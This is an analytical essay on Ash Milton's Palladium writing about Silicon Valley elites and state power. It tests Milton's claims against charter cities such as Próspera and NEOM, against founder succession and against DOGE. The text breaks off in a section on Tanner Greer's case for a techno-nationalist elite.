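# Ash Milton on Silicon Valley, Technology Elites and Political Power

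## Ash Milton, Palladium and the essays on technology and power

Ash Milton is an essayist and a contributing editor of Palladium, a San Francisco magazine about governance. Between 2018 and 2023, Milton wrote for the magazine on subjects ranging from Arctic shipping to Catholic political thought, and co-hosted its podcast for much of that time. A few of the essays concern how much political power the technology industry's leaders can have, what they could build with it, and whether the public is right to look to them for progress.

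The bylines under these essays include little more than a job title and a social media handle. Wolf Tivy, one of Palladium's two founders, gave some background in a May 2021 interview with the podcaster Will Jarvis, Narratives' *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* (2021). He said that Milton had worked with the founders almost from the start, that all three came from Vancouver, and that he and Milton by then made up the editorial team. The title "contributing editor" therefore understates Milton's role at that point.

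### Palladium and "governance futurism"

Jonah Bennett and Wolf Tivy founded Palladium in 2018. The American Governance Foundation, a charity, publishes it. Readers' donations and philanthropic grants fund it, along with a large gift in 2026 from a backer named Pardon. Palladium describes itself as non-partisan, publishes new long articles free online every week, and prints a quarterly edition for members. Its editor-in-chief is Samo Burja, who also founded Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy that helps run the magazine day to day.

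The phrase "governance futurism" appears at the top of the magazine's website. The thinking behind it goes back to Palladium's founding statement, *Towards the Post-Liberal Synthesis* (2018), which Bennett wrote. Bennett uses "liberalism" broadly to mean the order of individual rights, free markets, elections and limited government that the United States and its allies have upheld since the Second World War. The statement sets out four possibilities. Liberalism may be in less trouble than people think, it may fall through bad luck, such as a lost war, it may fail because of its own flaws, or it may have such flaws but still allow an orderly replacement that keeps most of what it achieved. Bennett directed the magazine's work toward the last of these. He argued that the replacement should incorporate criticism of liberalism from both left and right and start from how power works in practice,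 but he did not attempt a full alternative in that essay.

Tivy (2021) gave the project a more definite program in *A New Golden Age of Governance*, which names three large problems: an elite that can no longer change direction, industrial development that has stalled, and an environment that people must now learn to manage actively. The elite problem comes first because the other two need someone able to act on them. Tivy doubts that existing institutions can reform themselves, and expects renewal to come from small independent organizations that work on better principles and outlast the old ones. Tivy sees the magazine's job as supplying accurate information about how society works, offering visions of the future that people can rally around, and bringing together the people who might carry them out.

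That helps to explain why a magazine about government focuses so much on company founders. Palladium is also socially close to the industry. Its podcast guests have included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in AI companies, and Will Eden, a biotech investor at Peter Thiel's firm Thiel Capital. In Live Players' *Palladium, Intellectual Culture, and Silicon Valley*, Burja and his co-host Erik Torenberg discussed the magazine together with San Francisco's intellectual scene and the future of technology culture. But Palladium has not agreed that technologists should go their own way. In *we almost died last year*, a newsletter looking back over seven years, it takes credit for introducing many readers to the idea that retreating from society is no substitute for governing it well. Milton had been arguing a version of this since 2018.

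### The writing and the podcast

Palladium's author page lists 17 pieces under Milton's name. The first, on the quarrel between Eastern European governments and Brussels, appeared on September 29, 2018, the same day as Bennett's founding statement. Four more followed that year. Milton then published one to four a year, the last on November 24, 2023. Two of the 17 are interviews, one with the astronomer Martin Rees and one with the mercenary Simon Mann. Milton co-wrote one of the others, on liberal education, with Stephen Pimentel.

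Most of this work has nothing to do with technology. Milton wrote about Pierre Trudeau's remaking of Canada, the divisions among American workers, China's Belt and Road investment program, the revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire and the meaning of charity. Some of it still overlaps with the technology essays. In a 2019 review, for example, Milton treats the economist Mariana Mazzucato's *The Value of Everything* as a case for rebuilding the state's ability to act, which is also a theme of those essays.

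Web searches under Milton's name turn up no later essays at other outlets. Palladium was still publishing in November 2026, so the three-year gap is specific to Milton. It is unknown whether Milton stopped writing or moved to work that does not appear under that name.

Five essays matter most for the question of technology and political power:

- Milton (2018), in *Why Charter Cities Won’t Lead to Decentralized Government*, argues that charter cities, new cities with their own laws and administration, tend to strengthen the states that host them.
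- In Palladium's *Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization* (2020), written in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Milton contends that spreading power outward works when a capable central government directs it.
- Palladium's *The Rebirth of Industrial Mastery* (2021) is Milton's case that industrial progress depends on people who can create new institutions and on authorities willing to back them.
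- Milton's subject in Palladium's *You Can’t Trust the AI Hype* (2023), which came out in August of that year and concerns the tools of the time, is the gap between what investors believed about AI and what it was doing in ordinary workplaces.
- Milton (2023), in *You Won’t Survive As Human Capital*, claims that large organizations treat people as replaceable inputs, and that only small alliances of families can build something to take their place.

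Three questions recur in these essays, though Milton did not write them as a series and none sets out a general theory of technology elites. The first is whether technology leaders can escape or replace the state, which Milton examines by comparing governments and cities, from Honduras to Taiwan. The second is whether the founders of companies and other organizations can build institutions that last. Here Milton uses historical examples, from the Roman patricians to Henry Ford. The third is whether the technology industry deserves the authority it has as the supposed leader of progress, and for this Milton relies on market reports and on conversations with people who work in film, music, finance and law. Any theory that joins the answers is a reader's reconstruction, and has to account for possible shifts in Milton's emphasis over five years.

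### Four terms

Milton's vocabulary is mostly ordinary English, but a few words carry a more particular sense than they do in the news.

"Elite" is the only one of the four terms that Milton defines outright. The Palladium essay on industrial mastery defines a society's elite as the people who decide how its surplus wealth is used, whether or not they own it. Factory owners and landowners both own wealth and direct it. Medieval clergy, Chinese party bosses and the most senior American journalists don't own the wealth, but they belong to the elite because they influence where a society puts its money and effort. Similarly, if parents at a school raise funds and a committee of three chooses what to buy, the committee is the elite, even if its members gave the least. A very rich person may barely count as elite if others decide how the money is used.

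The meaning of "founder" has to be inferred from how Milton uses the word. In the same essay, Milton writes of the founders of companies, political machines and "other organizations", and contrasts acting as a founder with belonging to an existing institution. A founder in this sense creates an organization to pursue a goal that nobody has yet achieved. Someone who sets up the first volunteer ambulance service in a rural county qualifies, but someone who buys into a sandwich franchise does not. Presumably many people in San Francisco who call themselves founders don't qualify either, and Milton is scornful of "founder" as a personal brand.

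Milton uses "state capacity", a term from political science and economics, without explaining it. It means a government's ability to carry out its decisions. If a city council votes to repair every pothole by spring, the condition of the roads in April shows its capacity. Capacity is different from size, since a government can employy many people and finish very little. It is also different from harshness. In the decentralization essay, Milton credits both China and Taiwan with high capacity, though Taiwan's government relies far more on its citizens' trust.

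Milton argues in Palladium that the center and periphery of a political system need each other, whereas Americans tend to treat them as rivals in political argument. The center is the power that coordinates the system, and the periphery is everything that acts and experiments under it, such as cities, regions and firms. Similarly, a restaurant branch that knows its customers can try a new dish, and head office, seeing that it sells, can introduce it at every branch in the chain. These positions can change, and Milton notes that China, now a center, spent much of its recent history as an exploited periphery of other powers.

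### Whose views are whose

Milton's signed essays are the best evidence of what Milton thinks, and Milton is the sole author of all five listed above. But Milton also quotes other people at length, above all in the AI essay. When an investment manager suggests there that a large firm might use machine learning as a pretext for shedding weak staff, that is the manager's opinion and not necessarily Milton's. In the charter cities essay, Milton relays complaints by the economist Paul Romer and others about a project in Honduras, and Milton's conclusions depend partly on those reports being right. Milton's 2018 essay has since appeared in two of Palladium's print editions, which is good evidence that the editors thought it had held up, but weaker evidence that Milton would write it the same way today.

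The two interviews carry Milton's byline, but the ideas in them are mainly those of Rees and Mann. Milton and Pimentel wrote their essay together, and the byline doesn't show who contributed which idea.

The podcast is harder to use than the essays. Palladium's podcast page names Bennett, Tivy and Milton as hosts of the show, which ran to 102 episodes between 2019 and 2023. The descriptions of more than thirty episodes mention Milton, most recently in November 2022. Several episodes cover subjects close to those of the essays. In 2019 Milton took part in discussions of Palladium articles about Facebook as a rival center of power, and helped to interview Mark Lutter, a leading advocate of charter cities. Palladium's list of 2020 episodes includes one on Milton's decentralization essay and another, with the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, on whether the Bay Area could remake American politics.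 In later episodes, Tivy and Milton discuss the social role of billionaires and how societies cultivate elites.

These descriptions usually give the topic Milton discussed, with whom and when, but not what Milton concluded. For example, in its summary of a February 2021 episode on the GameStop affair, in which small investors drove up the share price of a video game retailer, Palladium asserts that power exists as "a set of deals", and that only people able to coordinate at the same level can rewrite them. The claim sounds like Milton, but Palladium names both hosts and credits it to neither, so it could as easily be Tivy's. Palladium does attribute an argument to Milton in one summary, of a September 2022 episode in which Milton was the guest and discussed the Grégoire article. According to that summary, Milton argued that Grégoire's beliefs anticipated those of later revolutionaries, but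 the episode has little to do with technology.

Milton is on the standing list of hosts but did not join every conversation. Tivy opened Palladium's *Nick Pinkston on Manufacturing* (2019), an interview with the founder of a San Francisco manufacturing company, by joking that the team had lost Milton somewhere in the cold wastes of Canada. Tivy's and Pinkston's comments on industrial policy therefore cannot be attributed to Milton. Guests' views cannot be attributed to Milton either, even when Milton was present. Tallinn was a guest in June 2020 and discussed the future of AI, but Palladium's notes describe Tallinn's career in some detail without recording how either host responded.

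Tivy's views are not a reliable guide to Milton's, although the two edited Palladium together and often sound alike. Tivy, who trained as a mechanical engineer, told Narratives that the work had come to seem irrelevant because the biggest problems were not engineering problems. Two years later, Milton criticized the technology industry for assuming that they are. The similarity is probably not a coincidence. But the two reached very different conclusions about AI in Palladium essays published a week apart. Milton wrote that nothing in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, offered even a theoretical way to change how institutions fundamentally work. Tivy's essay, published second, was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at any kind of thinking. According to its summary, such a system, if possible, would "probably kill us all."

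## Can technology leaders do without the state? Evidence from cities and governments

When Milton began writing about the idea of getting away from government, it already had a practical form. In a 2009 TED talk, the economist Paul Romer proposed that poor countries set aside land for new cities with better rules. Investors avoid many of these countries because they don't trust the courts or the officials, and the governments often have no workable plan for reforming either. A new city could start with fresh laws, borrow judges or administrators from abroad, and try out reforms that the rest of the country might adopt later. Libertarians and some people in the technology industry hoped such cities would also let people bypass slow old governments. In 2018 Milton argued that the cities they most admired were evidence against this.

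### What a charter city needs

A charter city needs territory, institutions and investment, and Milton asks who can supply each. Companies can invest as easily as governments can. In theory they could also supply institutions, meaning a legal code and the staff to apply it, although states have mostly done this so far. But only a state can offer territory. Buying a stretch of Honduran coast doesn't entitle a company to replace Honduran law there. Investors will put money in only if they trust whoever supplied the land and the laws.

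Every project needs a willing government, and Milton thinks secure governments have the most reason to be willing. A zone with its own rules is a political risk, since officials who profit from the old rules may obstruct it and the government's opponents may gain from the dispute. A government confident of staying in power has less reason to fear that the zone will undermine it. It can also wait years for the returns, spread them to the rest of the country, and bargain from a stronger position with the people whose cooperation it needs. Governments will therefore approve the zones they expect to benefit from, and the zones that succeed will leave their hosts stronger. Even if charter cities became common and power looked decentralized, the states behind them could be growing more powerful.

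Shenzhen is the clearest example. China supplied the land and the institutions before foreign companies came in. Special economic zones like Shenzhen also let Beijing bypass the mid-level officials whose failings it wanted to correct. Hong Kong inherited its legal system from Britain, and its highest court used judges from other Commonwealth countries, but the Communist Party decides what part the city plays in China's development. Dubai belongs to the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, and its business-friendly rules have not weakened the monarchs' hold on power.

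Honduras is Milton's contrasting case. By 2018 it had a legal framework for "employment and economic development zones", known by the Spanish initials ZEDE, and had attracted more attention from charter city advocates than any other country. President Juan Orlando Hernández supported the plan, but it had largely stalled. The government had asked Romer to chair a transparency committee, but the committee never met and he left. Mark Klugmann, a former Reagan speechwriter who sat on an early advisory commission, blamed members of the Honduran establishment who had no stake in the zones. Milton concluded that the country's leaders did not control enough of their own state to go ahead without risking their positions.

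Milton admits one major exception. Chinese investors have built zones in parts of Africa where the local government is far from secure. The one near Lagos, in Nigeria, is walled off from the city, and in 2018 its developers planned a separate harbor, power grid and police force. China is the strong state in this case, since it can guarantee investment and security from abroad. Milton infers that strong states will gain influence wherever weak ones can't govern. But if an outside power can stand in for a weak host, the main claim becomes that a zone needs some capable state behind it, though not necessarily the one that owns the land. The outside power may then gain more than the host. Hong Kong also fits this version better, since many of its institutions took shape while Britain governed it.

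### Centers and peripheries

Two years later Milton generalized the argument, explaining why centers and peripheries need each other. A center can coordinate people and act at scale, Milton wrote in Palladium, but it often lacks local knowledge and tends to keep applying an old solution in places where it no longer works. Cities, companies and regions know their own conditions and can try things out, and when one fails the others carry on. But they struggle with problems that require them all to act together. Milton's American examples of the two working together include the internet and GPS, which owe their existence to both government research agencies and companies. They also include the 19th-century "American System", in which the federal government used tariffs and transport spending to build up industry in the East and on the frontier.

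China's central government stayed in charge of its special economic zones throughout. Some of the expertise for the zones came from Hong Kong. Leung Chun-ying, later the city's chief executive, advised on Shenzhen's urban reforms and helped make Hong Kong a route for foreign investment into the mainland. Party leaders could watch what worked in the zones and adopt it elsewhere, and competition from the zones put pressure on institutions in the rest of China without exposing the whole country to foreign capitalism at once. But Milton thinks the party's fear of its own population limits how far it will let any experiment go, and calls that fear a failure.

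In Taiwan, a community of programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov-zero") had been building open-source tools for governance. Audrey Tang, a programmer who became digital minister, brought them into the government's work. From 2015 this collaboration led to vTaiwan and Join, two online platforms designed to reveal where people with different views on a policy could agree. By Milton's count, about half the population had taken part in such platforms. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Tang and the g0v programmers helped create apps that tracked where face masks were available, which reduced shortages. The government also linked its health insurance records to customs and immigration data, which volunteers could not have done themselves.

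The Taiwanese case is good evidence that the two levels can work together, but weaker evidence that cooperation explains how well Taiwan did. Milton wrote in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and Taiwan had other advantages, such as being an island. Milton concedes that a country as large and varied as the United States couldn't fully copy either Taiwan or China.

### The "barbell" and the Silicon Valley "fork"

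In the same Palladium essay, Milton proposes a "barbell" for the United States, with the federal government at one end, local bodies at the other, and little in between. Washington would deal directly with the local bodies best able to get things done, whatever their formal rank. Los Angeles and Utah, for example, might be able to organize similar numbers of people, so Washington could treat them as equals even though one is a city and the other a state. It could also let interested cities become something like special economic zones, free to experiment with housing, land policy, voting methods or data sharing without clearing each change through several layers of state and federal agencies. Washington could then help spread whatever worked.

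American cities get their legal powers from the states, which are part of the layer of government Milton wants to thin out. He doesn't explain how Washington would get around this problem. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a state governor's proposal to give similar powers to technology companies. In 2021, Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada, proposed letting them set up their own local governments. Any company that bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion could have imposed taxes and formed school districts and courts. The idea came from Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire. It drew immediate criticism, and Sisolak soon backed down. Berns had enough money to buy the land, but he still needed a government to grant him the powers.

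Milton's view of Silicon Valley follows from the same model. By 2020, American government looked so incapable that some technologists saw technology as a way to escape it. Milton thinks that withdrawal alone would achieve little, because it would leave the rest of the country without a center. If Silicon Valley built a real alternative, it would be creating a new center to replace the old one. Milton calls this a "fork", a programmers' term for copying a project and developing the copy separately, and adds that Silicon Valley would then have to "honestly confront its goals". Presumably this means that its leaders would have to decide what they were governing for, since they could no longer leave that question to politicians.

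Part of this is true by definition, since Milton would call any successful replacement a center. The claim is more interesting if it means that power tends to concentrate again even in projects designed to prevent it, but Milton gives no examples of that.

### How far the cases support the claim

The charter city argument has a selection problem, because Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Dubai are famous for having succeeded. Most of the other projects that Milton mentions, in countries such as Morocco, Oman and Indonesia, come from a Forbes article about cities that governments were still building, so they show who starts such projects but not whose projects work. The argument leaves out failed zones that secure governments started. If there are many, security may make governments more willing to start zones without making those zones more likely to succeed.

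Milton also doesn't make clear what counts as a secure state. Milton infers that Honduras's leaders were insecure largely from the fact that their zones had stalled, then uses that insecurity to explain why the zones stalled. In 2018, Milton argued that China's Communist Party could take the risk of Shenzhen because it felt secure, but in 2020 wrote in Palladium that the party feels, "for good reason", that its control is precarious. These claims could both be true of different periods or different threats, but the concept can't predict much if it lets us describe the same government as both secure and insecure. A better test would define security in advance, for example by whether a leader's opponents have a realistic chance of repealing the zone's law within ten years.

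Honduras and Saudi Arabia come closest to a fair test, because Milton judged both governments before anyone knew how their projects would turn out.

### Honduras and Próspera

The Honduran zones had a more violent political history than Milton's essay conveys. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) is a hostile account, but it sets out the laws and rulings clearly. Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow an earlier version of charter cities, which the Supreme Court struck down in October 2012. That December, Congress, then led by Hernández, removed the four judges who had opposed it. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again to create the ZEDE, which closely resembled the zones the court had rejected.

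Milton took the Saudi crown prince's removal of rivals as a sign of security. By that standard, Hernández should have looked fairly secure, since his side had removed the judges who stood in its way. Yet nearly seven years passed before the first zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán. A company led by the financier Erick Brimen runs it. According to Tercera Información, its backers include venture capital funds led by people such as Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. So Silicon Valley investors did get a charter city in Honduras, where Milton thought the project was not working.

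In 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court declared the whole ZEDE system, including Próspera, unconstitutional. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, a critical editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, attributes the ruling to the zones' autonomy, which affected the country's territory, courts and economy. Próspera continued to operate. In June 2026 El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as strengthening its hold on Roatán and pursuing a $10.7 billion international arbitration claim against Honduras. The next month Próspera agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

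The Honduran government has since been unable to settle on a policy. On July 17, 2026, the economy minister signed an agreement with Próspera that, by Pineda's account, recognizes it as a go-between with international investors. The same day, the foreign ministry announced that Honduras had ratified its return to ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between investors and states, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026). Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026) reports that membership took effect on August 16. But in September the state's legal office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by asking for talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Two days later, Cruz warned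 investors in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) that the special zones "remain legally void".

Much of this supports Milton. The divisions in the Honduran state that held the zones back before 2018 are still there, with one office signing agreements while another files complaints. Milton did not foresee that a zone could outlast its legal basis. The arbitration claim probably helps explain how this happened, since $10.7 billion is an enormous sum for a country as poor as Honduras and gives its government a strong reason to negotiate. The claim gives a private company real power, but only because states agreed to let investors bring such claims, so it is a poor example of doing without the state. Próspera has not obviously made Honduras stronger either, and a weak state may end up with a zone that it can neither use nor remove.

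### NEOM

NEOM is the harder case for Milton because the Saudi state hosting it is strong. In 2018 Milton described it as a planned industrial zone of 26,500 square kilometers, with $500 billion of investment and eventual extensions into Egypt and Jordan. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman directed it. Saudi Arabia wanted to depend less on oil and to find productive work for its young population, and Milton thought its leadership was stable enough to attempt controlled reform. If NEOM succeeded, it would bring growth and give the government somewhere to test new policies without disturbing the rest of the country.

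Saudi Arabia has since scaled back much of the plan as costs mounted. This is consistent with Milton's claim that secure governments find it easier to start such projects, and no court or rival party stopped this one. But it suggests that success also takes good judgment, which Milton's list of what secure governments can do leaves out, though it covers patience and bargaining power. Security may even make bad judgment more likely, because a ruler with no serious rivals has fewer people around him who can talk him out of a bad plan.

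### Power without territory

A company may not need to govern a place to have political power. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), the legal scholar Julie Cohen describes two other sources of power that the leaders of the largest technology companies have. Cohen calls these leaders oligarchs, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's term for people who control enormous wealth and use it politically to protect their fortunes and position. Milton's idea of an elite is broader because it also includes party officials who direct public money but own little.

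One source of a founder's power is control of the company. Many technology companies give their founders a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and each carries ten votes, while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 100 votes against 90 and can't be outvoted. Cohen gives Google, Facebook and Palantir as examples of firms whose founders have kept control through special share structures, although Apple and some others have not used them. Shareholders can't easily remove such a founder, and American law seldom makes executives pay personally when their companies break regulations. Government fines on the company may therefore have little effect on the person who runs it.

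The other source is infrastructure. Government agencies, schools, newspapers and businesses store data on these companies' computers and run on their software, and much of the public's information passes through their networks. Cohen argues that a state that depends on a company in this way has reason to bargain with it privately and enforce the law against it less strictly. Milton's model of territory, institutions and investment does not account well for this. A company that runs a ministry's computer systems supplies part of a country's institutions, but it does so inside an existing state and without seeking land.

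This is a serious objection, though some parts of it are better supported than others. The voting arrangements are on public record. The claim that these men can sway elections and "tank economies" is made without any measurements to support it, and Cohen describes the wider theory as speculative.

Cohen also agrees with Milton on a central point, that technology oligarchs need the state. Cohen says they find it "both hateful and necessary". They need it because it protects their property and is an important source of their revenue. The rocket companies SpaceX and Blue Origin, whose founders talk of settling space, compete for government contracts. Private colonies on Earth would still need outside labor, energy and computer chips, and most governments that might host them have been unfriendly. Milton gives no example for the point about forks, but Cohen's account of cryptocurrency provides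 one. Its inventors wanted to do without central institutions, but small groups of insiders came to control the technical standards, while ordinary users turned to exchanges and other intermediaries.

Founders who do want territory also tend to go through governments. Atal and colleagues describe how Dryden Brown, the founder of Praxis, a group that wants to build its own state, went to Greenland to try to buy it and found it was not for sale. Technology investors then encouraged the Trump administration to acquire the island. Forum contributors Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler add that governments press technology companies into service, particularly in the rivalry between the United States and China.

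Milton's claim that technology leaders can't escape the state therefore holds up well. Próspera, Nevada and Greenland all involve wealthy people who needed some government's permission or protection. The claim that successful projects strengthen the state behind them holds up less well. It fits Shenzhen, where officials could adopt lessons from the zone, but not a government that hires companies to do work it once did itself. Cohen warns that if private firms build all the rockets, public agencies will lose the ability to build them and will have to supervise the firms using whatever data the firms provide. The companies would still need such a state, but it would be getting worse at governing them.

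Milton's 2020 essay deals with this possibility better than the 2018 one. Milton wrote in Palladium that the two levels strengthen each other only when a working center directs the relationship, and that the United States no longer had one. In that situation, Milton expected the most successful local actors either to rebuild central power in their own region or to bid for it nationally. Some founders have since taken the second course by going into government, which suggests that they too regard the state as worth controlling.

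## Can founders build lasting institutions? Evidence from history

Technology leaders who depend on the state might still build something durable inside it or beside it. Milton explains how most fully in the 2021 essay on industrial mastery, which opens with President Kennedy's promise to put Americans on the moon. The mission needed new materials and computers, but Milton focuses more on the people. The public had to want the goal, and the government had to find people who could build new organizations and had to tolerate the disruption they caused.

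Milton thinks the Second World War had prepared that generation of founders and politicians. Jim Webb, who ran NASA, had been an executive at the Sperry Corporation, and the engineer Doc Draper had been a professor at MIT. Both had done similar work during the war. Founders and politicians already knew one another and how each side could be useful to the other.

### From approval to authority

Milton's explanation starts with "sanction", meaning approval. Most people choose a path by noticing whom parents, teachers and other authorities praise and reward. If those authorities honor people who start new things, more people will take the risk. Milton argues in Palladium that American authorities now reward caution. Talented children spend more than a decade on tests and volunteer hours, and many of those who reach Harvard or Yale go on to consulting or finance. Those employers have little reason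 to change a system that keeps sending them anxious, risk-averse recruits.

Would-be founders also need mastery of a whole field, not just of one specialized job in it. Henry Ford worked as an engineer at Edison's lighting company before he reorganized car manufacturing around the assembly line. Taiichi Ohno spent his career in the Toyoda family's businesses, first in textiles and then in engines, and designed the Toyota Production System, which relies on small inventories and workers trained to run several machines. Elon Musk, whom Milton treats as something of an exception, had not worked in rocketry before he founded SpaceX, but he taught himself the subject and hired people with decades of experience. Milton thinks most of this learning has to happen outside established institutions, and perhaps outside the United States. Whoever revives American chipmaking, for example, will probably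 have to spend a long time in Taiwan.

Founders who succeed on a large scale and gain the acceptance of existing authorities can then grant legitimacy to others. Milton's example is the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of going to college. Milton considers the money less important than the message to ambitious students that they don't need a degree. But Milton doubts that anyone has yet replaced the lasting ties the old universities formed, and thinks it would be easier to compete with Yale than with Skull and Bones, its best-known secret society.

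Some of these examples fit the theory badly. Ohno rose inside a family firm, NASA was a government agency, and Edison encouraged Ford's work on cars. A good patron may matter more than independence. The process also has trouble getting started, because founders usually need recognition from existing authorities before they can confer it on others. Milton says the authorities in a stagnant society see founders as threats, but answers that they may still back founders who seem aligned with them. That could work, but it would favor the founders who challenge the authorities least.

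The technology industry disappoints Milton by this standard. A coding boot camp may teach programming more efficiently than a four-year degree, but its students still compete for a better place in the same crowded job market. Milton sees the personal "founder" brand as another case of conformity disguised as rebellion. Founders who get rich often put their names on university buildings, fellowships and charities with little effect, buying prestige from old sources when they could have created new ones. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 American Affairs essay sympathetic to the industry, includes a similar complaint that earlier technology donors often copied the "Davos playbook". It describes newer donors as more ambitious and more interested in speeding up science as a whole than in paying for another research center.

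### Dead plans and succession

Milton calls America a country "littered with the wreckage of dead plans". A plan is dead when an institution still operates but has lost the purpose it was founded for. Western Union built a telegraph monopoly from the 1850s onward, but by the early 2000s it had dropped telegraphy for money transfers and other services. It stayed in business through acquisitions and exclusive agreements, which Milton attributes to what remained of its old monopoly power, but it no longer led American telecommunications.

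Milton argues that plans die because much of the knowledge behind them is hard to write down. A successor may learn a founder's rule without learning why it exists or when to break it. In Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020), a public conversation, Milton called one version of this "losing the joke". A group keeps its real reasons private and never teaches them to its successors, who come to believe the account it gave the public. Milton thought something like this had happened to neoconservatism by the time of the Iraq War.

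Whether an institution lasts in more than name depends on succession. Milton's remedy is long immersion in the organization, since the more people understand how all of it works, the more possible successors it has.

Toyota complicates the idea of a dead plan, because the Toyoda family's move from textiles to engines was as large a change as Western Union's move from telegraphs to payments. Milton's distinction seems to be that some leaders re-found a company around a new plan, while others rely on an old advantage. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply without first looking at which company did better.

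Successors may also need to reject what they learned. *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* (Kabaservice, 2026) gives the example of the Corning Glass Works. Amory Houghton Jr., its president in the late 19th century, opposed hiring academically trained scientists and refused to automate the making of light bulbs. His sons did both behind his back and kept the company solvent.

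Milton also wants founders to act as owners, with a deep personal knowledge of what they have built. But ownership can hinder succession. *Founder Succession*, a study of 15 chief executives, found that founders of smaller private firms usually had enough power to decide when a handover took effect. It found no relationship between a firm's size or growth rate and how long the founder stayed. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*, however, the researcher Kim argues that investors shouldn't remove founders automatically, because founders often have the authority and vision to change a company from within. Both points make the founder's willingness to change very important, which Milton says little about.

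### Burja's theory and the missing failures

Samo Burja, now Palladium's editor-in-chief, has a broader account of history that he calls Great Founder Theory. He thinks a few people shape society, more through the institutions they leave behind than through their famous deeds. On this view, Napoleon's legal code and system of conscription matter more than most of his victories. Burja also distinguishes "live players", who can do new things, from "dead players", who can only follow a script.

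Milton's dead plans resemble Burja's dead players, and both writers stress knowledge that is hard to write down. But in the 2020 conversation Milton mostly asked questions, including whether Burja's theory was individualistic, and did not endorse all of it. Burja told Palladium that it is very hard to predict where founders will come from, so he takes them as given. Milton uses his theory of sanction to try to explain why some societies produce more of them.

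Both rely heavily on famous successes. Readers of Burja's essay *The Succession Problem* asked him for real examples of successful succession, and one warned against choosing only examples that suited the argument. Another pointed out that many church congregations work well without a powerful leader. Burja acknowledged a similar problem in the 2020 conversation when he discussed children trained from birth for greatness. He said that we hear about John Stuart Mill but don't necessarily see the failures.

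Suppose 1,000 people leave secure careers to master a difficult field, and five of them build great companies. All five will have taken risks and immersed themselves in their work, but so will the other 995. A 20-year-old can learn from biographies of the five how a founder might succeed, but not whether to leave college. A fairer test would compare people who won a Thiel Fellowship with applicants who narrowly missed one, and count the failures in both groups.

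### SpaceX, NASA and DOGE

In the 2021 essay, Milton asks what could happen if SpaceX "systematically placed its people" in important NASA roles. Milton gives the idea one sentence, but it follows from the rest of the theory, since people who had learned SpaceX's way of working might spread it through an older institution.

The US government later tried something that looks similar when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025, with Musk at its head. Few founders have had so much official backing from a national government. Agencies set up DOGE teams to help review their contracts, grants and property.

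According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported DOGE's aims, DOGE cut federal employment by nine percent in less than ten months but did not reduce spending. Its original target was $2 trillion in savings. Cutting salaries could not have saved that much, because most federal spending goes on transfer payments, and Cato puts the workforce at only about 8 percent of the total. DOGE also claimed $110 billion in savings from contracts, grants and leases. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that some of these savings were wrong or lacked evidence. The largest error it describes is a claimed saving of $1.7 billion on a military health contract that the government had neither ended nor reduced.

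The political scientist Henry Farrell blames the culture that produced DOGE. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley's thing about Great Men*, he argues that its engineers were ignorant of the structures they were demolishing. He also regrets that DOGE took over the US Digital Service, a government technology unit he admired for its curiosity and focus on practical problems. The White House maintains that Trump has made the government more efficient. E&E News' *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* reports that DOGE's temporary organization expired on July 4, 2026, and that the budget director, Russ Vought, said there would be no closing report.

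DOGE's record doesn't refute Milton's suggestion, which was about rocket engineers joining a space agency, where they would already know the work. Milton also expected this kind of influence to take prolonged involvement. DOGE sent teams into agencies of every kind to look for cuts, and its temporary organization had an end date from the start. Its record does count against the cruder idea that talented outsiders need only a president's backing, which Milton's emphasis on mastery already gave good reason to doubt.

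NASA has not tried systematically placing people from SpaceX in its leadership either. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, is a SpaceX enthusiast who founded a payments company and has twice flown to orbit in SpaceX capsules, but he was a customer and never rose through SpaceX's ranks. Below him, the agency still relies on its own veterans. Lori Glaze, the head of human spaceflight, retires on December 31, 2026, after more than 19 years at NASA. Joel Montalbano, a former manager of the space station program, will fill the post temporarily, and NASA has not named a permanent replacement, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Names Joel Montalbano Acting Associate Administrator as Glaze Retires* (2026).

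A Pentagon office called Unit X may be a better precedent. Kabaservice describes how Silicon Valley teams worked there with small government units under several administrations, and delivered faster and at lower cost than the large defense contractors. His account relies on a book by the office's founders, who had a strong incentive to present it favorably.

### How ambitious should a technology elite be?

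Tanner Greer, a writer and China researcher, thinks technology leaders should aim to become a governing class. He argues this in *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, his American Affairs review of a book by two executives of the software company Palantir. His model is the "Eastern Establishment", the Northern industrialists, financiers and politicians who by his account led American business and government from the Civil War to about 1930. They formed connections during the war by raising regiments, selling government bonds and running supply lines, and afterward used those connections to build railroads and a national market.

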